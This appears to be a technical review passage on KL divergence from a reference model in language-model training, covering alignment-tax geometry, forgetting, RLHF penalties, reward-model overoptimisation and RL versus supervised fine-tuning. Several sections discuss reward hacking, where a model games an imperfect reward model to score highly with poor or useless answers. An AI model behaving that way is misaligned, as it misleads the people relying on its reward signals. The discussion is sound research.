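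In the three-token example, the log probabilities change by −0.336, 0 and 1.099. Half their variance is 0.092 nats, far below the true reverse KL of 0.161, because the formula is accurate only for small changes and the probability of "Sorry" triples. If all the changes are a tenth as large, the formula gives 0.00092 nats and the true value is 0.00098.

This smaller shift lowers the probability of "Sure" by 1.5 points and raises "Well" by 0.2 and "Sorry" by 1.3, all within the ceiling of 2.2. For small shifts, a score changes by approximately its covariance with the logit changes, so it rises if the responses that gained probability were mostly good ones. The variance of the logit changes, and therefore the KL, is the same whether the score rises or falls.

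Variance also explains why two interventions of equal size can cause very different amounts of divergence. Raising one token's logit by 0.1 produces a divergence of about 0.00125 nats if the token has a probability of 0.5, and 2,500 times less if it has a probability of 0.0001. Raising every logit by 0.1 produces none, since the probabilities stay the same. Steering vectors of equal length, added just before the output layer, can therefore differ greatly in the divergence they cause, depending on which logits they change.

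Even a single vector has different effects in different contexts. If a model is choosing between two tokens, a given small change to the gap between their logits produces about 25 times as much KL divergence when the model is evenly split as when it is 99% sure.

A change to the weights passes through the network before it reaches the logits, so its effect also depends on the input. Weights that a prompt hardly uses can change a lot without noticeable drift on that prompt. The length of a steering vector or the size of a weight update is therefore a poor substitute for measuring KL.

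### Young's geometry of the alignment tax

Young uses the quadratic formula to ask how much safety a given amount of drift can buy, and at what cost. An intervention shifts the model's internal state by δ, and the length of δ may not exceed a budget B, which stands for the limit that a KL penalty imposes. One direction of unit length, v, increases safety. Another, c, is the direction in which a capability score rises fastest. The gain in safety, ΔS, is how far δ extends along v, and the change in capability, ΔC, is how far it extends along c. If the angle between v and c is α, the most safety available for a given change in capability is

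$$\Delta_S=\Delta_C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^{2}-\Delta_C^{2}}$$

Only the plane containing v and c matters, and the allowed shifts form a disc in that plane. For a fixed change in capability, the formula gives the largest shift towards safety within the disc.

With a budget of 1 and an angle of 120°, the straight path along v gains 1 in safety and loses 0.5 in capability. Holding capability fixed gains sin 120°, or about 0.87, in safety, so avoiding the whole capability loss gives up about 13% of the safety gain. A path halfway between the safety and capability directions gains 0.5 in both. All three paths use the full budget, so in Young's approximation they have the same KL from the reference model, and measuring drift would not distinguish them.

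Young summarises the geometry in a tax rate τ, the square of the cosine of α when there is only one capability. The safety gain available at no cost to capability is then B√(1 − τ). With a budget of 1:

| Angle between safety and capability | Capability change on the straight path | Safety gain with capability held fixed | Tax rate τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
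| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Squaring removes the sign, so τ is the same at 60°, where making the model safer also makes it more capable, as at 120°, where capability falls. The lost sign also affects Young's discussion, which treats an angle near 0° as the hard case, in which capability falls almost one for one as safety improves. By the paper's definitions, capability rises one for one at that angle, and the hard case is 180°. Safety and capability can improve together in one of Young's special cases, called a "negative tax", but the rate alone cannot identify it.

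The theory's main prediction is that developers could measure the rates before training to learn which skills alignment will harm most. The sign matters here because squaring the rates makes a skill that alignment will improve look as much at risk as one it will harm. Using the unsquared cosine would avoid this mistake.

The circular budget also simplifies by assuming that equal steps in any direction add the same KL. Young corrects for this by measuring the angle after rescaling the space by the Fisher information, which can greatly change the answer. Suppose that a step along the safety direction adds 1 unit of KL and an equal step at right angles to it adds 100. The 120° angle becomes 170°, and holding capability fixed leaves only 17% of the possible safety gain. If the two KL values are swapped, the angle becomes 93° and almost all of the gain remains.

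Young also argues that part of the tax should shrink as models grow. Two unrelated directions in a space of d dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/d, so accidental overlaps shrink as d increases, while overlaps that come from the tasks themselves remain. One of Young's examples of an overlap that remains is between persuasive writing and manipulation, which draw on some of the same skills.

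The paper has no experiments. Its theory fits several earlier results, including those of null-space training, which is meant to hold capability fixed, but Young does not count these as evidence because any theory with an adjustable overlap would fit them. The theory also assumes that safety and capability correspond to linear directions, and it describes only small changes averaged over many inputs.

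### Forgetting as divergence on old data

One measure of capability is cross-entropy loss, the average negative log probability that a model gives to the correct token. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, shows that if a model has fully learned an old task, the rise in its loss on that task after new training equals the average forward KL, KL(old ‖ new), on the old task's data.

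At each token, the new model's extra loss is the logarithm of the ratio of the old model's probability to the new model's. Forward KL is the average of this quantity over the old model's outputs. If the old model's probabilities match the data, forward KL equals the average extra loss on the data.

If they do not match, the change in loss includes a second term, which can be large and either positive or negative. In the three-token example, if the correct tokens occur 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, the loss rises by exactly the forward KL, 0.126 nats. If the correct token is always "Sure", the loss rises by 0.336 nats. If it is always "Sorry", the loss falls by 1.099 nats, so using the formula for a fully learned task would mistake a large improvement for forgetting.

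Störk measured the mismatch on two small language models, Pythia-410m and Pythia-1b, after training them on four kinds of text in turn. KL exceeded the rise in loss by 0.14 to 0.23 nats per token, because the models used for comparison had converged on their training passages but not on the held-out ones. This gap is large, since the loss itself rose by only 0.164 nats per token in the smaller model and 0.399 in the larger. Two models that differed only in random seed were 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token apart, so some drift of this kind involves no forgetting.

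In a separate experiment with deliberately noisy labels, further training raised the loss on the old task's training data by 1.99 but lowered it on fresh data by 3.37. The model had forgotten errors it had memorised, which would have shown up as severe forgetting if measured on the training data. The choice of old data therefore matters as much for measuring forgetting as the choice of prompts does for the σ√(2KL) bound.

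Störk derives another exact formula for a model trained with squared-error loss in which only the last layer learns. The formula has the same quadratic form as the Fisher approximation. Forgetting comes only from the part of the update along directions that the old task's inputs use. Some forgetting is unavoidable when two tasks require different outputs for the same inputs. Störk calculates that at least 97% of the forgetting in the Pythia experiment was avoidable in principle.

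Linear and quadratic approximations describe a model near its starting point, but training can move it much further. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested this on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. While fine-tuning the models on new facts, they tracked each earlier fact's margin, the gap in log probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. A linear model fitted to the effects of tiny weight changes predicted how other small changes would affect the margins, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on the linear model failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times as large as any they had used to check the linear model.

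Su and Zhang then used the same measurements for a more modest purpose, to put an upper bound on the probability that a fine-tuning run makes the model forget a given fact. Their full bound covers only facts for which R is smaller than a, where a is the distance between the fact's margin and a boundary just above zero, and R measures how much the margin's sensitivity to small weight changes varies during the run. This bound held in all 112 combinations of model, data and settings that they tested, and none of the facts it certified was lost in 34,256 checks, but it certified only 23.8% of the eligible facts. A simpler version that ignores R certified 81% but failed in 14 of the combinations, always on facts for which R was at least as large as a.

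The formal proof covers only the linear approximation of the model, so the evidence that the bound works for the model itself is experimental. It comes from runs of 40 or 80 steps with plain stochastic gradient descent. After about ten steps with Adam, a common optimiser for language models, the margins no longer responded in proportion to the size of the test changes.

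## Penalties for leaving the reference model in preference training

Developers who train a model on human preferences usually penalize its KL divergence from the reference model. They want the penalty to stop the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward model and to preserve the model's general capability. The evidence that it preserves capability is much weaker than the evidence that it prevents exploitation.

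### The objective and its solution

Standard RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If π could be any distribution at all, the best one would be

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

π* is the reference distribution with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". Rewriting the objective in terms of π* gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the objective is highest when π equals π*.

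Suppose the reference model gives a good answer with probability 0.1 and a bad one with probability 0.9, and the rewards are 1 and 0.

| β | Probability of the good answer | Reverse KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 nats |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.58 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 nats |

With β = 1, the model that scores highest on the objective still answers badly 77% of the time. Any model that always gives the good answer is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 nats from this reference, so no training method could fully correct the fault with less drift. If the reference had given the good answer half the time, the same correction would have taken 0.69 nats. Part of any measured drift therefore reflects how wrong the reference model was. Ranking the four models in the table by closeness to the reference would put the worst one first.

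Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a β value from one paper means little with a different reward model. According to Lambert, the first team to apply RLHF to language models chose a target KL instead of a fixed β. At each step, the software raised β by up to 2% if the KL was above the target and lowered it by up to 2% if the KL was below. Later teams mostly went back to a small fixed value.

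*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) uses the objective alone to derive a limit on the drift. The reference model has zero penalty, and π* scores at least as well on the objective, so the reverse KL of π* can be at most the gain in average reward divided by β. In their work on the theoretical limits of alignment, Monteiro Paes and colleagues use an exact version, in which the gain equals β times the sum of the reverse and forward KL. In the last row of the table, the gain of 0.9 equals 0.1 × (2.3 + 6.7).

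*Style-Debiased DPO* uses its limit on drift from the reference model to argue that preference training approximately preserves stored knowledge. The limit gives little assurance at common penalty strengths. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it allows up to 10 nats of drift, and the general ceiling on changes in a test score already permits any change at 2 nats.

### Faults and preferences that survive the penalty

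Developers can counter a fault in the reference model by exaggerating the reward for correcting it. In an example from *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which uses the same probabilities as the first row of the table, raising the good answer's advantage from 1 to 3 raises its probability from 0.23 to 0.69. An infinite advantage would raise it to 1, but the paper warns that the much larger divergence from the reference model could lead to reward hacking, where a model earns high reward with poor or incoherent answers.

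DPO has a related problem because it measures the changed model's preference between two responses relative to the reference model's. In the example above, the reference model is nine times as likely to give the bad answer as the good one. A changed model that is only twice as likely to give the bad answer has improved on the reference, so DPO starts to weaken its correction while the model is still usually wrong. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies this early weakening as a flaw.

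Many questions have no single best answer, and people prefer different ones. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that a model should then give each answer as often as people prefer it, and that the KL penalty prevents this. With β = 1 and two possible answers, the aligned model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times the share of people who prefer that answer. If 70% of people prefer the first answer and the reference model gives it 10% of the time, the aligned model gives it 21% of the time. This mismatch occurs even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. If the reference model never gives an answer, neither does the aligned model, an extreme case that Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

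They tested how often reference models come close to it. For pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length explains part of this imbalance, since a short response can be many times as probable as a long one of the same quality, so some of the imbalance may have little to do with opinions.

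Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a reward for variety, which removes the reference model from the solution. On its own this worked badly, because it also gave probability to meaningless text. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They then restricted the variety term to responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept a KL penalty for the rest. The method was designed to remove the reference model's bias, but it still needed that model to identify natural language. For Llama-2-7B, the KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57.

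A weak penalty distorts preferences in a different way. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, which greatly over-represents the majority's preferences. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers and the reference model is evenly split, β = 0.1 gives the majority's answer a probability of 98%. This matters little if the other answer is wrong, but it is a loss if the two are equally good ways to begin a story.

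In theory, training should preserve variety among equally good answers. Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.08 and 0.02. They earn the same reward, so training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and their ratio stays at four to one for any β. *SAGE* (2026) describes this as a weakness for reasoning, because a correct but unusual method stays rare.

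In practice, variety often shrinks further. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that this happens because a real network can only approximate the ideal solution. At β = 0.01, two extra percentage points of accuracy offset 2 nats of drift from the reference. A model that repeats one reliable answer can therefore score higher than a slightly less accurate model that keeps the reference's variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the aim of maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

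*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) changes the penalty to compare the two models only on their correct answers. Moving all the probability from wrong answers to correct ones then incurs no penalty, as long as the correct answers keep their four-to-one ratio. In the paper's experiments, this loosened the limit on accuracy and preserved variety among correct answers, though not perfectly, because changing one response in a real network affects others. This is one of the few penalties that distinguish correcting a fault from losing something useful, but it requires a way to tell which answers are correct.

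### How far a model can follow an imperfect reward

A reward model only approximates what people want, so a language model that optimises it too hard can get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its judgements to train smaller proxy reward models, optimised language models based on GPT-3 against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

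The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the reverse KL, and a and b as constants fitted to the data, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n score peaks at 6.25 nats and returns to its starting value at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave better gold scores.

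Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise it. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Ranking them by KL would therefore favour best-of-n, even though its best result was lower. Gao and colleagues argue against comparing methods by KL because some changes to a model increase it without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. KL is still useful for comparing runs of the same method.

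Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one did not improve the gold score at a given KL, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did raise the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between apparent and real quality. They warn that this result may depend on training settings. The gold score measures only how good responses are by the gold model's standards, so its decline does not measure lost knowledge or reasoning.

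*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's judgements are used as the gold standard. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the gap between a model aligned with the true reward and one aligned with a proxy depends on the proxy's mean squared error and on 1/β. With a weaker penalty (smaller β), the same errors therefore widen the gap more. The proof assumes that the proxies are right on average, so it doesn't cover systematic errors such as a preference for long answers.

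How much drift is worth allowing also depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a gain in true reward of roughly

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the KL budget. The part with K comes from the same inequality as the σ√(2KL) ceiling on changes in a test score. The part with log M reflects how little a limited set of comparisons can reveal about which responses are best. Once K exceeds log M, further drift brings no more real improvement, and it may do harm.

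To test how the formula depends on M, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew with the square root of log M, which fitted far better than growth with M or its square root. In the formula, using 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, growth with log M itself fitted almost as well. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates RLHF, but did not train a language model with reinforcement learning.

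### When a small divergence hides a large error

These curves suggest that a low enough KL keeps a model in the range where the reward model is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, which means that very large errors are rare but not rare enough. (The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.)

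Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a useless response a score of 1,000, and the reference model writes that response once in a million times. A trained model that writes it once in a hundred times raises its average measured reward by about 10, with a reverse KL of only 0.082 nats. If another useless response scores a million and appears once in a trillion times, writing it once in 100,000 times raises the average by the same 10 points with a KL of 0.00015 nats. If this pattern continues for even rarer responses, a model can reach any measured reward with an arbitrarily small KL. Nearly all its responses stay the same, so their real quality does not improve.

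This strategy stops working with light tails. If the probability of a score of t falls as e^(−t), the same gain of 10 points requires about 10 nats of KL divergence, however far into the tail the model goes. Kwa and colleagues also proved that true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that it has no upper limit and that the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. They think real errors probably are not independent of quality.

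They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. Using the best one in 1% of responses would raise the average reward by only 0.026 and add about 13 nats of divergence from the reference model. So these reward models do not seem to have heavy tails, and a reward with a fixed maximum cannot have them.

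Even with heavy tails, the theorem shows only that such a model exists, not that training would find it. It also shows little about lost capability, since the changed model in the example behaves like the reference 99% of the time. But it does show that a model can have high reward and low KL without being successfully aligned. This failure is easy to miss because the model would look like the best one available on the usual plot of reward against KL.

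### Lost reading scores that the penalty did not restore

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known direct test of whether a KL penalty preserves capability. To make InstructGPT, an early assistant, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then applied RLHF with a KL penalty. People preferred the results by a wide margin, but scores on several older tests fell. The table shows scores for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, with worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP ask questions about a passage, and HellaSwag asks how a description continues.

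| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

For the last column, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}[\log\pi(x)]$$

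This rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well while it learns from the reward model. It recovered most of the losses in the table and hardly changed how people rated the answers.

They then tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining term. Using the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they removed that term and raised the KL coefficient β step by step to 2.0, 100 times its default value. They also measured the divergence from the original GPT-3 instead of the fine-tuned model, so that the penalty would pull towards the model with the better scores. Performance on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. With the pretraining term, a coefficient γ of 20 or more restored performance with a much smaller loss of reward. The KL penalty still improved the quality of the answers. Even with pretraining data included, people rated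 the models poorly at β = 0 and β = 2, and highest at around 0.01 to 0.02.

The likely explanation is that the two terms measure drift on different text. The KL penalty compares the models on their responses to customers' requests, most of which are very unlike a reading test with worked examples. Pretraining text is much broader, so the added term limits change on kinds of text where the penalty has no direct effect. Ouyang and colleagues likewise concluded that the pretraining data was critical.

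The extra pretraining term also did more than preserve old skills, since the HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's, but it did not recover everything. On DROP, without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the RLHF model scored 13.1. Adding pretraining data raised the RLHF model's score only to 15.2. Fine-tuning on demonstrations had already lowered the score to 15.8, so a penalty for leaving the fine-tuned model would have kept most of the loss.

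Model averaging is another way to recover lost skills, and it needs no pretraining data. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Yong Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested a weighted average of the model's parameters from before and after RLHF. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, mainly on OpenLLaMA-3B, this gave a better trade-off between alignment and forgetting than a wide range of other methods. The trade-off depended on which layers they averaged, so they developed a version with a different mixing ratio for each part of the network.

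Averaging moves the whole model back towards its starting point, on target prompts as well as ordinary ones. This can undo part of the alignment, as it did in the earlier merging experiment with Gemma-3-12B. Closeness to the reference model helps only if developers then check that the changes they wanted have survived.

### Reasoning models trained without a penalty

In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer, so there is no reward model to exploit. Lambert notes that such rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation and that developers of reasoning models have often dropped the KL penalty. DAPO was an early example, and it scored far higher than the more restrictive SimpleRL in the earlier token-level comparison. The two recipes also differed in other ways, so the higher score cannot be attributed to the missing penalty alone.

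More controlled comparisons give similar results. In Shah and colleagues' training runs, weaker penalties gave higher accuracy on both mathematics and physics. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a fairly strong penalty (β = 0.04) delayed training collapse but substantially lowered accuracy.

By 2026, large developers had also dropped the penalty when training agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement, and the training recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert's team tested a small penalty on TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

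*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* offers a theoretical reason for the mixed results.

The 2025 paper finds that if the base model is already capable, a penalty preserves variety and helps generalisation but somewhat lowers training accuracy. If the base model is weak, the penalty can hold back learning, much as it preserved the bad answer in the two-answer example.

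The penalty may also fail to preserve the reference model's full range of reasoning. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions of KL during reasoning training. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse KL, which the penalty measures, but the forward KL fell much more slowly and performance suffered. The paper attributes this to the model keeping some of the reference's ways of reasoning and abandoning others, a change that barely raises reverse KL. A low penalty during training is therefore poor evidence that the model can still do everything it could before.

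Penalties still help keep training stable. To save time, large training runs often train a model on responses written by a slightly older version of it. Shah and colleagues trained two models this way, one on mathematics and one on a number puzzle. Training was unstable without a penalty and stable with a very small one (β = 0.005), but only when they implemented it in one of the two ways that had also been stable in their other experiments.

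Lambert argues that for agents, the main danger is now drift from the version of the model that generated the training responses, rather than from the starting model. In TMax, instability grew when tasks took more than 10 turns and was absent below five. Newer methods therefore skip the update for any token whose probability differs too much between the current model and the version that generated it. This limits how far the model moves at each update, but many small updates can still move it far from the starting model.

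## Fine-tuning experiments on whether divergence predicts forgetting

A KL penalty limits drift on the prompts used in training, but in the InstructGPT experiments even a strong penalty did not fully restore scores on other kinds of test. Shenfeld and colleagues (ICLR 2026) nevertheless argue that divergence on a new task is enough to predict what a model forgets elsewhere. If they are right, developers could estimate the side effects of training without testing every old skill. Most experiments on this question involve teaching models chemistry, arithmetic or new facts, so they bear only indirectly on alignment.

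### Reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, one task at a time. They compared SFT with GRPO, which rewarded correct answers and had no KL penalty. The SFT answers came from stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks: HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval and WinoGrande. They also trained a robot-control model, OpenVLA 7B, to pick up a can in a simulator, and checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

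Results for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) depend on the training settings, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping old skills. With reinforcement learning, scores on old tasks hardly changed as the new-task score rose. SFT reached similar new-task scores only by losing old skills, most sharply in mathematics.

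In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same gap on other tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, which included two safety tests, with negative losses indicating improvement.

| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
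|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

How much a model forgets during SFT depends a lot on the learning rate. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 synthetic news passages. At the learning rate where the model learned the most news, its score on hard mathematics fell from 49.9% to 24.5%. A lower rate kept mathematics at 45.2% and still raised its score on questions about the news from 15.5% to 36.3%, compared with 40.9% at the higher rate. In Chen and colleagues' experiments,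 low rates reduced forgetting but never produced the same score on the trained task, even with more passes through the data.

### How well divergence predicts the loss

To compare possible predictors of forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more training runs than were practical with language models, so they built a small image task. A three-layer network is given a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising items of clothing, with 500 images for each. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing, with about 500 runs and checkpoints per training method.

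They then fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each candidate. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight change, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

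Forward KL predicts forgetting only slightly better than reverse KL, so the toy task gives little reason to prefer one direction. Both predict it much better than the measures based on weights and activations. One of the weight measures used Fisher information from the clothing task and should approximate the KL on that task when updates are small. Its R² of 0.58 suggests that many runs changed the weights too much for the approximation to hold.

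The same kind of curve fits the language models less well, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the scatter to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the errors average zero. But the errors of a least-squares curve with a constant term always average zero, so that average does not rule out other causes of forgetting.

Chen and colleagues checked whether forward KL predicts forgetting in their two smallest models, estimating the KL from 100 examples of the trained task. They included a third method, Self-SFT, which trains on correct answers written by the starting model. Each table cell gives the KL, then the drop in performance on other tasks, in points.

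| Model and trained task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 52.4, 6.9 | 61.1, 26.2 | 2.6, 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 39.3, 34.6 | 48.4, 28.9 | 4.1, 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7, 25.3 | 1254.7, 24.2 | 70.6, −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 25.0, 3.0 | 47.8, 6.2 | 1.5, 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 3.0, 14.0 | 9.2, 11.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1, 19.5 | 846.6, 29.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

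GRPO has the lowest KL and the lowest loss in every row, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But in four of the six rows, the kind of SFT with the larger KL forgot less. In this experiment, KL therefore separates reinforcement learning from SFT but does not predict which kind of SFT forgets more.

Divergence predicts forgetting even less well across tasks. Training Llama on Countdown with GRPO produced a KL divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting, while training Qwen on MMLU with Self-SFT produced a divergence of only 3.0 but lost 14 points. Across all 18 runs, the correlation between divergence and forgetting is 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27% of the variation. Countdown's very large KL values distort the correlation, but taking the logarithm of the KL only raises it to about 0.62.

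Padmanabhan and colleagues measured KL per token, which avoids part of the problem with length. For each of two models and two sets of documents, they compared six versions of the model, each trained differently. On the news passages, the correlation between KL and forgetting ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. On the biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55, and the fourth was 0.39. With only six points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual threshold, and none did. These results are too weak to refute the claim, and they give it little support.

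Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) give a more direct counterexample in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, using either reinforcement learning or SFT, and measured forward KL on the old tasks. The reinforcement learning model had the larger KL but kept more of its old abilities. They suggest that internal structure matters more than outputs. The reinforcement learning model still relied on about 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the original model used for chemistry questions, compared with 52% for the SFT model.

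This result comes from a single model, and the reinforcement learning run started from the SFT checkpoint, so it had more training in total. The attention heads were ones that mattered for chemistry, the new task, so their overlap is weak evidence about how the model preserved older skills. But the result fits the earlier point that a model can diverge on old prompts in ways that don't affect its scores.

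### Training on the nearest correct answers

The strongest evidence in Shenfeld and colleagues' paper comes from changing the training labels. In the digit task, many sets of labels are equally correct but lie at different distances from what the network already does. Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the starting network gives each even digit a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. The table compares three ways to train it, assuming that the trained network gives 0.001 to every digit it was not trained to answer. All three get the parity right 99.5% of the time.

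| Labels for even digits | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| All five even digits equally | 0.20 nats | 0.56 nats |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 1.09 nats | 2.81 nats |
| Always 0 | 1.77 nats | 3.69 nats |

Shenfeld and colleagues trained networks on all three kinds of label. The first kind, which they call the oracle distribution, keeps the network's existing preferences among the correct digits and excludes the incorrect digits. Networks trained with SFT on these labels forgot less than networks trained with reinforcement learning. The other two sets of labels gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but their results fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL. In another test, a network trained with SFT on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning-trained network matched that network on both tasks. So what the model learns to output seems to matter more than the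 algorithm used to train it.

The oracle labels also show why reinforcement learning tends to stay close. Let p be the starting model's distribution and q any distribution that always answers correctly. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big)-\ln p(\text{correct})$$

The last term does not depend on q. The first is zero when q equals p restricted to correct answers, so this restricted distribution is the nearest one to p that always succeeds. Rejection sampling produces it by drawing answers from the model and discarding the wrong ones. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward does something similar at each step, sampling from the current model and making the successful answers more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, repeating this leads to the nearest model that always succeeds. Neural networks do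 not generally meet those conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but does not guarantee the result of any particular run.

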